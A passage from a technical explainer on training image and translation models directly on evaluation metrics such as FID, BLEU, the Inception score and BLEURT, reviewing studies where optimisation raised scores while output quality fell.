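The number of images was the harder problem. A batch of 1,024 is too small to give a full-rank covariance for 2,048-dimensional features. The estimate has no variance in 1,025 of the 2,048 directions, however varied the generator's images are. If the generated and real features had the same distribution, with equal variance in every direction, the true distance would be zero, but the distance estimated from such a batch would average at least 59% of the features' total variance. With 50,000 images, the error would be about 1%. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

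Calculating gradients through 50,000 images at every training step is impractical because the computer would have to store the intermediate calculations for all of them. Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, avoids this by estimating the distance from many images but calculating gradients for only the latest batch. They use it for post-training, or further training of a finished generator on a new objective. The method represents the real images only by their mean and covariance, which are calculated once in advance.

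In the version with a queue, training works like this:

1. Before training, generate enough images to fill the queue, for example 50,000, and store their feature vectors.
2. At each step, generate 1,024 new images, add their feature vectors to the queue and drop the 1,024 oldest.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance of the whole queue, and from them the Fréchet distance to the real images.
4. Calculate the gradient as if the older feature vectors were fixed numbers, and adjust the generator.

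At this rate the queue turns over completely about every 49 steps, so the old features come from a slightly earlier version of the generator.

The other version stores no features. It keeps a running average of the mean, $m$, and of the second moment, $S$, which is the average product of each pair of features:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, m_{\text{batch}}, \qquad S_t = \beta\, S_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, S_{\text{batch}}.$$

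The covariance is then $C_t = S_t - m_t m_t^\top$. Yang and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 0.999$, so a batch's weight halves about every 690 steps. Again, only the latest batch carries a gradient. This version gave slightly better scores than the queue. Using statistics from the current batch alone made the generator worse than before.

It is easy to work out what the gradient does when there is a single feature. If the generated images have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the real ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, descent on the distance moves a generated image's feature value $x$ towards

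$$T(x) = \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma}(x - \mu).$$

The earlier generator has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, and the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image with a feature value of 1.3 is one standard deviation above the generated mean, so the gradient pushes it towards 1, which is one standard deviation above the real mean. An image at −0.3 moves towards −1. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that FD-loss also moves images with many features along the optimal transport map, which turns one bell curve into the other with the smallest average squared distance moved.

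No image therefore has a particular photograph to imitate. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) points out that FD-loss matches the overall distribution and not the distribution for each class. The loss therefore also does not depend on which image belongs to which request. If a generator swapped all its cats and dogs, the loss would stay the same. In practice, post-training starts from a generator that already draws what the user requests, and the loss does not reward swapping.

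FD-loss can also combine several feature spaces. Simply adding the distances would not work well, because their scales differ so much. Before post-training, the generator pMF-B is at a distance of 18.77 with SigLIP2 features, 3.31 with Inception and 0.59 with MAE. SigLIP2 would supply 83% of the sum and MAE less than 3%. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by its own current value:

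$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{\mathrm{FD}_i}{\mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{FD}_i) + c}.$$

The label sg stands for "stop-gradient", meaning the algorithm treats the denominator as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero, and all the weights $w_i$ are 1. Every term then has a value of about 1, and a 10% reduction in any distance counts about the same.

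### Results on ImageNet

pMF-B is a one-step generator, which means that it turns random noise into an image in a single pass through the network. Yang and colleagues post-trained it on Inception features alone, at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, for 50 epochs (each epoch uses as many generated images as ImageNet has training photographs). FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81, about half the 1.68 of real validation photographs. The FD ratios also fell in the feature spaces that had played no part in training:

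| Feature network | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (used in training) | 1.98 | 0.48 | 76% |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 35% |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 26% |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 38% |
| SigLIP2 | 31.03 | 26.02 | 16% |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 10% |
| Average (FDr6) | 13.70 | 10.81 | 21% |

This is the best evidence that FID by itself can be a useful loss. The other five ratios also improved, which would be unlikely if training had only exploited quirks of the Inception network. But the improvement is much larger in the space used for training, so most of the gain in FID does not carry over to the other spaces.

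Yang and colleagues also report precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble generated ones. In a longer run of 100 epochs, recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76, close to the 0.66 and 0.75 measured for real validation photographs. The original pMF-B seems to have produced typical-looking images from too narrow a range, and the gain seems to have come mainly from making them more varied.

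The most striking result comes from JiT-L, which normally takes 50 steps and 200 passes through the network to generate an image. When Yang and colleagues took its output after a single pass, the FID was 291.59 and none of the images made sense. After 50 epochs of training on Inception features, the one-step version had an FID of 0.77, compared with 2.59 for the original in 50 steps. Its FDr6 fell from 214.75 to 12.86, but the 50-step original was still better at 10.73. Some of the one-step version's images also had artifacts.

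The gradient of a distance between means and covariances was enough to turn useless output into recognisable pictures, without a discriminator, a second network to copy or a target for any single image. This would be hard to explain if Inception's statistics captured little about what images look like. However, JiT-L started with a lot of knowledge, since it had already learned to produce good images in 50 steps.

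Yang and colleagues trained three families of generators, in three sizes each, on Inception features, and all of them reached FIDs between 0.72 and 0.79. They also trained all of these models on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, which lowered the largest pMF model's FID from 2.29 to 0.77 and its FDr6 from 6.87 to 1.89. Three of the six networks in FDr6 were used in this training, so the other three are more informative. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, average the ratios for those three, and this average fell from 6.09 to 2.69.

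The method also appears to work for text-to-image models, judging by examples. Yang and colleagues post-trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, to generate an image in one pass instead of 56. They used the same three feature spaces with two sets of reference images. The model trained towards 3 million web photographs produced photographic images, and the one trained towards 60,000 stylised images from GPT-4o produced images that looked more like illustrations. The loss makes images resemble the reference set, so it makes them realistic only if the reference set consists of photographs.

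### What people preferred

All of these measurements rely on neural networks, so Yang and colleagues also had people compare the images. Each voter saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class, without knowing where they came from, and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. When a post-trained model was compared with its base model, both grids started from the same random noise. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

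Voters preferred the post-trained models to their base models in all three families. Each base model ran at the settings that gave its best FID, so a one-step JiT model beat an original that could use all its steps. Voters still preferred real photographs to the best generator, the largest pMF model after post-training. FID wrongly ranks that generator (0.77) well ahead of real photographs (1.68). FDr6 ranks them correctly, with 1.89 for the generator and 1 for the photographs.

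However, every post-trained model in this study had trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together. The votes therefore support FD-loss with three feature spaces and do not test training on FID alone. The only evidence for the pMF-B model trained on Inception features alone is the researchers' own impression that its images looked better than before, though not as good as those from models trained on newer features. Gao and colleagues later found that a long run of Inception-only training can keep lowering FID while the Fréchet distance in another feature space gets worse.

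Seventeen people is also a small group, although each cast about 170 votes. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support. It compares generators using a different kind of distance, averaged over 14 feature networks and scaled so that real images score 1. The largest pMF model trained with FD-loss scored 2.05, the best result for any one-step generator before the paper's own. This distance captures differences beyond means and covariances, so the model's high ranking does not depend on the Fréchet formula.

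Other groups soon took up the idea. *RepFlow* (2026) applies FD-loss to features that the generator's own training produced. But the Fréchet distance may not be the best choice. Zhang and colleagues trained pMF-B for 10 epochs on Inception features with six methods, and FD-loss had the worst FDr6, at 13.05, while the others ranged from 11.32 to 12.73. This result weakens the case for FD-loss in particular, but it is consistent with the broader claim that generators benefit from training on a distance between whole sets of images.

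### Medical images

*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (Marshall, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tests FD-loss by whether the generated images are useful. The generators draw a scan to fit a given outline of an organ and its tumour, so each scan is already labelled and can serve as extra training data for a second network that finds tumours. According to Marshall and colleagues, ordinary training minimises the error per pixel, which smooths out the irregular edges that many tumours have.

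They post-trained the generators with a queue of 5,000 feature vectors, using two collections of liver CT scans (LiTS and MCT-LTDiag) and one of brain MRI scans (BraTS). For the liver they used features from MedDINOv3, a network trained on abdominal CT images, and for the brain they used BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical pictures and their captions. They then trained tumour-finding networks on different data and tested them on real scans from other patients. The scores are Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between the predicted and the true region, with 100 for a perfect match:

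| Extra training data | LiTS, tumour | MCT-LTDiag, tumour | BraTS, enhancing tumour | BraTS, dead tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 45.9 | 61.4 | 36.3 |
| Rotated, stretched and similar copies of real scans | 44.9 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 47.6 |
| Generated scans, no FD-loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Generated scans, FD-loss on Inception features | 44.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 | 42.9 |
| Generated scans, FD-loss on medical features | 52.3 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 47.4 |

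With medical features, FD-loss improved the generated data in every column, by 5.4 points on LiTS and by 1 to 3.6 points elsewhere. For the brain scans, plain copies of real scans still gave slightly higher overlap, although FD-loss did better on a measure of the distance between predicted and true boundaries. Marshall and colleagues do not report having radiologists assess the images. Still, their evaluation measures success at a practical task, finding tumours in real scans, rather than another distance between feature vectors.

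The gains are probably slightly overstated, because Marshall and colleagues tried four feature networks on each dataset, and the figures in the last row are for the network that did best overall in the same tests. On LiTS they also tried using only parts of the Fréchet distance. Matching only the means lowered the tumour score to 27.3, and matching only the covariances gave 41.7, both worse than leaving out FD-loss.

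Training on Inception features, which amounts to training on FID, also did worse than training without FD-loss in three of the four columns. The Inception network learned from everyday photographs, and its features may miss much of what distinguishes one tumour from another. This study therefore supports Fréchet distance as a loss when the features suit the images, and gives a reason not to use FID for medical scans.

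## The case that direct optimisation finds bad outputs with high scores

The good results so far came from fairly restrained optimisation, which set only a few weights, trained briefly or started from an already capable generator. Critics of direct optimisation argue that BLEU, IS and FID also give good scores to many outputs that people judge to be bad, and that a strong enough optimiser will find them. Researchers have produced such outputs for all three metrics, some by trying to break the metric and others by accident while working on something else.

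### Searching for the highest BLEU

Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2014), in *BLEU Is Not the Colour*, were looking for good translations to use in tuning a German-to-English system. They had reference translations, so they searched for the output with the highest BLEU. Their program, Docent, holds a complete translation of a document and improves it by trial and error:

1. Start with the output of Moses, a standard statistical system that they had tuned to BLEU with MERT.
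2. Make a random change at a random place, such as translating a phrase differently, swapping two phrases or moving several phrases together.
3. Keep the change if it raises the BLEU of the document. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat a million times for each document.

Docent normally keeps a change if it raises the weighted sum of features, which includes the language model's score for fluency. Smith and colleagues set all the weights to zero, so only BLEU counted. Over 52 documents with 3,052 sentences, the average BLEU rose from 19.4 to 47.8, while the language model's scores fell. When they read the output, most of it was nonsense, which is consistent with the language model's lower scores.

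The researchers repeated the experiment in *Climbing Mount BLEU* (2016) with about 33.5 million steps per document, or more than half a million proposed changes per sentence. The average BLEU rose from 19.3 to 50.4. They then compared the original and high-BLEU versions of the first 100 sentences themselves, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 59 cases and the high-BLEU version in 23, and found no difference in 18. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The sentences that got worse often got much worse, while the improvements were mostly slight.

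Here is one of their examples, with BLEU calculated for the single sentence and punctuation marks counted as words:

| | Text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system. | 1 |
| Before the search | in this sense, undermine these measures in the democratic system of the united states. | 0.21 |
| After the search | the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american. | 0.58 |

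The original translation is ungrammatical, but a reader can work out what it means. The new version is made almost entirely of pieces of the reference and is unintelligible. "The democratic system of the united states" was a good translation, but the reference words it differently, so keeping the phrase would not have helped the score.

In another sentence, the search moved a word that didn't fit the reference to the end. The German says that something is a risk factor for several other types of cancer, and the reference leaves out the word "cancer". The original translation, "there is also a risk factor for a number of other types of cancer.", was fine apart from beginning with "there" instead of "it". The search changed it to "it is also a risk factor for a number of others. cancers". A phrase-based system normally has to translate every source word, so the search couldn't drop "cancers".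 It put the word after the full stop, where it doesn't interrupt a run of matching words. The sentence's BLEU score rose from 0.57 to 0.91.

Smith and colleagues also checked whether the starting point or a weak search algorithm had caused these results. When they started from random translations, with an average BLEU of 3.6, the search reached 50.2, almost the same as before, and produced the same kind of nonsense, often with the same fragments. They then replaced the human references with random translations that Docent had generated, so that the system was certain to have all the phrases it needed. With these references, the search reached an average BLEU of 98.4, which showed that the algorithm could find a reference that the system was able to produce.

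With human references, the system lacked some of the necessary phrases, and a score of about 50 was probably close to the maximum. Smith and colleagues attribute the nonsensical output to how BLEU scores such partial matches. It favours long runs of matching words and takes no account of the meaning of the text between them. A translation's BLEU score can therefore rise without the translation becoming closer to the reference in any way that matters to a reader.

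They also point out that BLEU was originally validated on translations of different quality, not on translations found by searching for higher BLEU scores. Good translations can have high scores even if most high-scoring translations are not good.

An important limitation is that the search needed the reference for every sentence it translated. A system in use has no reference, so it could produce such nonsense only if it had learned a pattern from its training sentences that also raises BLEU on new ones. Smith and colleagues raised this question in 2014 and left it open. They thought the usual choice of features made it unlikely that tuning would lead to such translations, but that blindly tuning to BLEU could bring a system dangerously close to them.

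### How many bad translations share a score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, had already given a reason to expect scrambled sentences. BLEU checks which runs of words appear in the output, but not where in the sentence.

The false translation in the first example about the committee was "the committee will not vote on the plan on Friday". Two of its nine pairs of neighbouring words, "will not" and "not vote", are missing from the reference. Cutting the sentence at those two places gives three pieces: "the committee will", "not" and "vote on the plan on Friday". No run of words that matches the reference crosses a cut, so reordering the pieces loses no matches. "Vote on the plan on Friday not the committee will" therefore has the same BLEU, 0.66, which is higher than the correct translation's 0.64.

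In general, a sentence of $k$ words has $k-1$ pairs of neighbours. If $b$ of them match the reference, there are $k-1-b$ places to cut and $k-b$ pieces, which can go in

$$(k-b)!$$

different orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues apply this to a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami. It has 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching pairs, so there are 8 pieces and 8! = 40,320 orders. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane". For some sentences from one of the best systems in a 2005 evaluation, the number of orders exceeded $10^{73}$, which takes at least 55 pieces.

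The words outside the matching runs can also be replaced with any others without lowering the score. In the Miami sentence, "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would leave the score unchanged.

Counting these sentences does not show that an optimiser will find them. A scrambled sentence has about the same score as the original (a lucky new match could raise it slightly), so an optimiser would favour it slightly at most, and would not avoid it. But if nearly all the sentences with a given score are scrambled, a search guided only by BLEU will probably end up with one of them. This fits what Smith and colleagues found after they switched off the language model.

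The number of possible orders also falls quickly as a translation approaches the reference, as Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge. The correct sentence about the committee has only one unmatched pair, so its two pieces can go in two orders. The other order, "on the plan the committee will vote on Friday", is awkward but still understandable. A search that reaches a BLEU of 98 can therefore produce little nonsense. Nonsense is a bigger problem at middling scores, where many pieces can still be rearranged, and most real translation systems score in that range.

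### Near-perfect Inception scores

For the Inception score, the example of two overlapping bell curves from Barratt and Sharma, in which the best generator outputs only plus and minus infinity, shows why optimisation moves away from the data. If each curve has a variance of 2, the ideal classifier gives a number $x$ a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

of having come from the curve centred on +1. A generator that outputs −1 and +1 equally often produces the most typical number from each curve. The classifier is only 73% sure about those numbers, so the score is 1.12. Outputting −5 and +5 raises the classifier's confidence to 99.3% and the score to 1.92, although only about one number in 400 from the right-hand curve is above 5. The limit at infinity is 2. Every step away from zero makes the classifier more certain, so there is never a point at which an optimiser should stop.

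Barratt and Sharma did something similar with images. To get both certain predictions and an even spread over the 1,000 categories, they used this procedure:

1. Choose a starting image and one of the 1,000 categories.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the classifier's probability for that category, and change the pixel slightly in that direction.
3. Repeat until the classifier is nearly certain.
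4. Use the next category for the next image, and start again after the last one.

Optimising the Inception score directly, starting from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, produced a score of 900.15 out of a possible 1,000, when the highest published scores were around 10. The resulting pictures looked no more like photographs than the GAN's original output did. When Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels instead, the score was even higher, at 986.10. Real ImageNet photographs scored far lower in their tests, at about 64.

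These are the adversarial examples that Salimans and colleagues warned about when they introduced the Inception score. However, Barratt and Sharma edited each image separately rather than training a generator to make such images. A generator uses the same parameters for all its images, so it might not have been able to learn so many separate edits.

Yang and colleagues showed in 2026 that a generator can also get an extreme score with bad images. As a stress test, they trained the one-step generator pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one, which makes each training step much larger. These are the results, with real photographs for comparison:

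| | IS (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | FDr6 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 232 | 1.68 | 1 |
| pMF-B before the test | 255 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| pMF-B after the test | 660 | 2.09 | 50.66 |

(Real photographs score 232 here and 64 in the earlier tests, which is another reason not to compare Inception scores between papers.)

The two standard metrics, IS and FID, both improved, but the images had clear artifacts and unnatural colours. Anyone using only those metrics would have chosen the damaged generator over the original. FDr6, which includes five other feature networks, nearly quadrupled.

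The training must have changed the generator in ways that improved its Inception-based scores but made its images worse. Such large training steps can also damage a generator by making training unstable, but random damage would be unlikely to improve IS and FID at the same time. Yang and colleagues present this run as a deliberate extreme, but they add that they kept getting similar models in their early experiments, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1, Inception scores between 500 and 900, and poor images. These models were one of their reasons for developing FDr6.

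### Noise that improves FID

Gao and colleagues left the pMF-B generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all of its images, choosing the pattern only to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, a 23% reduction, although the noise was plainly visible and the images looked worse.

Adding the same noise to every image can lower FID because FID compares averages over the whole set, and a fixed pattern can change those averages. In the earlier example with one feature, the mean of the generated images was 0.5 too high, which accounted for 0.25 of the distance of 0.29. If a pattern lowers this feature by 0.5 in every image, the means match and the distance falls to 0.04, whatever the pattern looks like to a person. With 2,048 features, one pattern can't correct everything at once, but it can still reduce the total distance.

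FID can also fall without any visible change to the images. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a different distance for comparing image sets, describes a method that gives each image a target feature vector, chosen so that the whole set has nearly the right mean and covariance. An optimiser then alters each image's pixels to bring its features close to the target. This cut FID to 11.2% of its original value, which would normally count as a major advance in image generation, although a person could not see any difference in the images.

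An older study, *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022), constructed images of random noise with an FID of 1.05 to ImageNet, lower than the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for real photographs (though FIDs from different papers are only roughly comparable). It also raised the FID of real ImageNet photographs to about 7,900 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. For comparison, the meaningless one-step output of JiT-L had an FID of about 292 before any training with FD-loss.

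These attacks prove that terrible images can get a very good FID. They are weaker evidence of what a generator will learn, because most of them adjust every image separately, as Barratt and Sharma did. The single noise pattern is more worrying because a generator could learn to add it to every image, and training on FID would reward this.

### Failures in ordinary training

The altered images, the noise attacks and the run at 100 times the usual learning rate were all deliberate attempts to get a good score with bad output. The BLEU search is harder to classify because Smith and colleagues were looking for good translations in 2014 and were surprised to get nonsense. By 2016, though, they were examining high-BLEU translations on purpose. Also, nobody translates or trains by searching for the highest BLEU with every other feature switched off.

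The 2005 evaluation gives some idea of what happened to BLEU under normal tuning. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human ratings for seven Arabic-to-English entries. Six came from automatic statistical systems, most of them tuned to BLEU. English speakers produced the seventh by choosing between alternative machine translations of the phrases and then correcting the result. Human judges ranked this entry first, but its BLEU score was only the sixth highest. Across all seven entries, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in human ratings of how much of the meaning was conveyed. Without the human-assisted entry, it explained 87%.

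Six systems are a very small sample. BLEU ranked the automatic systems sensibly against one another, but it gave too low a score to a better translation that used different words from the references. This result doesn't suggest that ordinary tuning had filled the translations with nonsense that scored well.

The evidence of trouble is more direct for FID. Gao and colleagues post-trained the generator JiT-B with FD-loss on Inception features alone. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, the FD ratio for Inception fell by 29.4%, while the ratio for CLIP, which was not used in training, rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking". It happened without an extreme learning rate or a designed attack, and well before the end of their standard training run of 125,000 steps.

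Yang and colleagues' results for JiT-B seem to agree. Training on Inception features alone gave it an excellent FID of 0.76 but raised its FDr6 from 15.65 to 22.48. However, the original JiT-B passes through its network 200 times to make an image, and the trained version does so only once. Their other generators took a single step both before and after the training:

| Generator | Passes before | Passes after | FDr6 before | FDr6 after training on Inception features |
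|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 200 | 1 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 200 | 1 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H | 200 | 1 | 7.66 | 10.18 |
| pMF-B | 1 | 1 | 13.70 | 10.66 |
| pMF-L | 1 | 1 | 9.09 | 6.19 |
| pMF-H | 1 | 1 | 6.87 | 4.86 |
| iMF-B | 1 | 1 | 15.29 | 11.34 |
| iMF-L | 1 | 1 | 9.06 | 6.63 |
| iMF-XL | 1 | 1 | 8.39 | 6.01 |

FDr6 got worse for all three JiT models and better for all six of the others. The JiT figures reflect two changes, a new objective and a much faster way of generating images, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase in FDr6 to FID.

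The single pass doesn't explain the whole increase either. When Yang and colleagues trained JiT-B on three feature spaces instead, it still generated images in one pass, and its FDr6 was 5.53. Gao and colleagues report that its average ratio on the three networks not used in training was 8.45, compared with 15.06 for the original in 200 passes. A one-pass JiT-B can therefore beat the original in feature spaces it was not trained on, but training on Inception features alone did not achieve this.

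One of Yang and colleagues' routine experiments avoids the problem of unequal passes because its generator, pMF-B, takes one pass throughout. The experiment tested how many old feature vectors FD-loss should keep in its queue. With a queue of 50,000, both FID and FDr6 improved. With 500,000, FID still improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but FDr6, the broader measure, worsened from 13.70 to 17.67. At 1,024 new images per step, the larger queue holds features from up to about 490 steps earlier, so the generator was training on badly outdated statistics.

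Longer training doesn't always cause this. Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B and JiT-L on Inception features for 50 epochs and, in separate runs, for 100. The longer runs had slightly better FID and FDr6, with FDr6 falling from 10.81 to 10.66 for pMF-B and from 12.86 to 12.75 for JiT-L. Gao and colleagues report the divergence for one model and one other feature network, and it may depend on the model.

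A worse ratio in another feature space also doesn't prove that the images are worse. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on SigLIP2 features, its FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71, yet they thought the objects in its images looked better than those from the model trained on Inception features. The rise in the CLIP ratio could likewise have been harmless. Gao and colleagues show obvious artifacts in images from generators trained with FD-loss, but nobody has collected human ratings for JiT-B at 50,000 and 75,000 steps. The blind comparison of translations is better evidence that people dislike the output, but the optimisation in that case was much less realistic.

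Some deterioration during training happens because the generator gets worse at its own objective, not because it exploits the score. Gao and colleagues extended a run of JiT-B on three feature spaces to match the computing time of their own, slower method. FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71, even though Inception, the network FID uses, was one of the three. The average ratio for the three networks used in training rose from about 2.6 to 6.8, when it should have fallen if the generator had been exploiting its objective. The average for the other three hardly changed, going from 8.45 to 8.63.

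## The case for learned translation metrics as objectives

Some researchers conclude that BLEU was simply a bad target because it matches words without regard to meaning. They propose instead training translation systems on learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) gives two reasons to expect better translations from training on a learned metric than on BLEU. First, candidate translations often differ only in words that the reference doesn't contain. BLEU gives these candidates the same score, so a system can't learn which is better, but a learned metric can tell them apart. Second, people care about several qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a network trained on their ratings should give each roughly the right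 weight.

### How BLEURT and COMET work

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, a language network that had learned from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. BERT reads the reference and the candidate translation together and returns a vector $v$ that represents the pair. A final layer turns the vector into a predicted rating,

$$\hat{y} = Wv + b,$$

and training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT itself to reduce the squared difference from the human rating.

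Human ratings are scarce. The 2017 training set from WMT, an annual translation competition, had only 5,360. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained BERT on synthetic data before training it on human ratings. They made about 6.5 million altered copies of Wikipedia sentences by replacing words, dropping words, or translating a sentence into another language and back. BERT learned to predict nine properties of each original and its copy, including the BLEU score between them and whether one contradicts the other. On the 2017 test data, the resulting metric, BLEURT, had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.48 for BLEU.

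COMET also uses the source sentence. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, used XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on text in many languages, to turn the source, the candidate and the reference into vectors $s$, $h$ and $r$. They combined these into one longer vector,

$$x = [\,h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The last two parts show how far the candidate is from the source and from the reference on each entry. A small network converts $x$ into a score and learns from human assessments. Another version learns from pairs of translations, and moves the better one closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

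For English to German, the version of COMET that learned from pairs gave the higher score to the translation people preferred in about 71% of cases, compared with 62% for BLEU. That is a clear improvement, but COMET still ranked the two translations wrongly in more than a quarter of cases.

### Training on BLEURT

Shu and colleagues took translation systems that had already finished likelihood training and trained them further on BLEURT. For each source sentence, the system produced ten candidates. The algorithm picked out the one with the highest BLEURT, $Y^+$, and the one with the lowest, $Y^-$, and minimised

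$$\max\big(0,\ m - s(Y^+) + s(Y^-)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the system's own score for a translation, and the margin $m$ grows with the difference in BLEURT. The loss reaches zero once the system favours the better candidate by at least $m$. These were the results for translation into English:

| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
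| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Crowd workers then compared translations of 50 sentences for each pair of systems, with three workers per sentence. They didn't have to know the source language, so they mostly relied on the reference. For German, the BLEURT-trained system kept more of the content (coverage) in 23% of cases and less in 12%, with the rest tied. It conveyed the meaning better (adequacy) in 21% and worse in 19%, again with the rest tied.

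The gain in coverage, 23% to 12%, could easily be chance because it is only about 11 sentences to 6, though Shu and colleagues call it a clear sign of improvement. Training on BLEU did better on adequacy against the same original system, winning 29% and losing 7%. When workers compared the two trained systems directly, BLEURT training won on adequacy (24% to 17%) but lost on coverage (20% to 25%). These votes don't establish that BLEURT is the better target.

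The Japanese result supports the case for BLEURT more. BLEU fell by eight points, which would normally suggest much worse translations, yet the workers were almost evenly split between the old and new translations on all three criteria. Much of the drop seems to have come from harmless changes of wording. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about as good and 5 worse.

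### Choosing translations with a learned metric

There is stronger human evidence for using learned metrics in MBR decoding. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and returned the one with the highest average score against all of them:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{y} u(h, y),$$

where $u$ is the metric, with the sampled translation $y$ standing in for a reference. Professional translators marked the errors in the results. A major error counted 5, a minor one 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. The usual method, beam search, looks for the translation that the system considers most probable. For English to German, they found:

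| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT (newer version) | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with an older BLEURT | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with a newer BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| A second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Optimising either version of BLEURT gave significantly better translations than beam search, although their BLEU scores were much lower. For German to English, the newer BLEURT lowered the error score from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference was not significant.

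The table also shows that BLEURT overrated the translations it selected. It scored them above the human translation, but the professional translators gave them about four times the human translation's error score.

MBR decoding also needs a good translation system. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller system, selecting translations for BLEURT raised the score slightly compared with beam search, from 69.7 to 70.5, but lowered the translators' average rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6.

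### Universal translations

Training for longer produced a much more obvious failure. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise translation systems for several metrics, including BLEU, BLEURT and COMET. The systems translated in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. As the team trained on each metric, they tracked how the others changed.

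Training on BLEURT collapsed for English to German and English to Chinese. In German, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The system translated many different English sentences as versions of one garbled German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and staff and contains the made-up word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). It produced one version 689 times and another 386 times, together covering more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences.

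Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because it gets a high BLEURT score whatever the reference is. The review scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a".

MRT makes such a sentence spread quickly because it raises the probability of candidates that score above average. The hotel review can score above average for any source sentence, while a correct translation does so only for source sentences with the same meaning. Once the review appears among the candidates for many source sentences, every training step makes it more common.

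The proposed cause is the training data. The English–German collection contains many hotel reviews with similar wording, so the translation system could easily produce them. BLEURT was trained on ratings of translations in the same field and on millions of synthetic pairs, which may have amplified the same bias. Yan and colleagues did not retrain BLEURT without hotel reviews to check this. Frequent sentences can't be the whole explanation, because the collection also has the reviews in English, yet training on BLEURT did not collapse for translation into English.

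BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, also failed. A German-to-English system trained on it often produced nothing but "Mallorca!" repeated. Yan and colleagues suspect that any metric based on such probabilities will favour text that is easy to generate.

Training on COMET or UniTE, another learned metric, did not cause a collapse. Training the English-to-German system on COMET raised its COMET score by 13%, its UniTE score by 10 to 11% and its BLEURT score by about 2%, but lowered its BLEU score by 15%. COMET and UniTE both build on XLM-RoBERTa, so they may share weaknesses, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a fault common to all the metrics. They also had no human ratings, which are hardly needed to judge the hotel review but are needed to decide whether the COMET-trained translations were better.

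They found two ways to prevent the collapse. One was to mix MRT with ordinary likelihood training:

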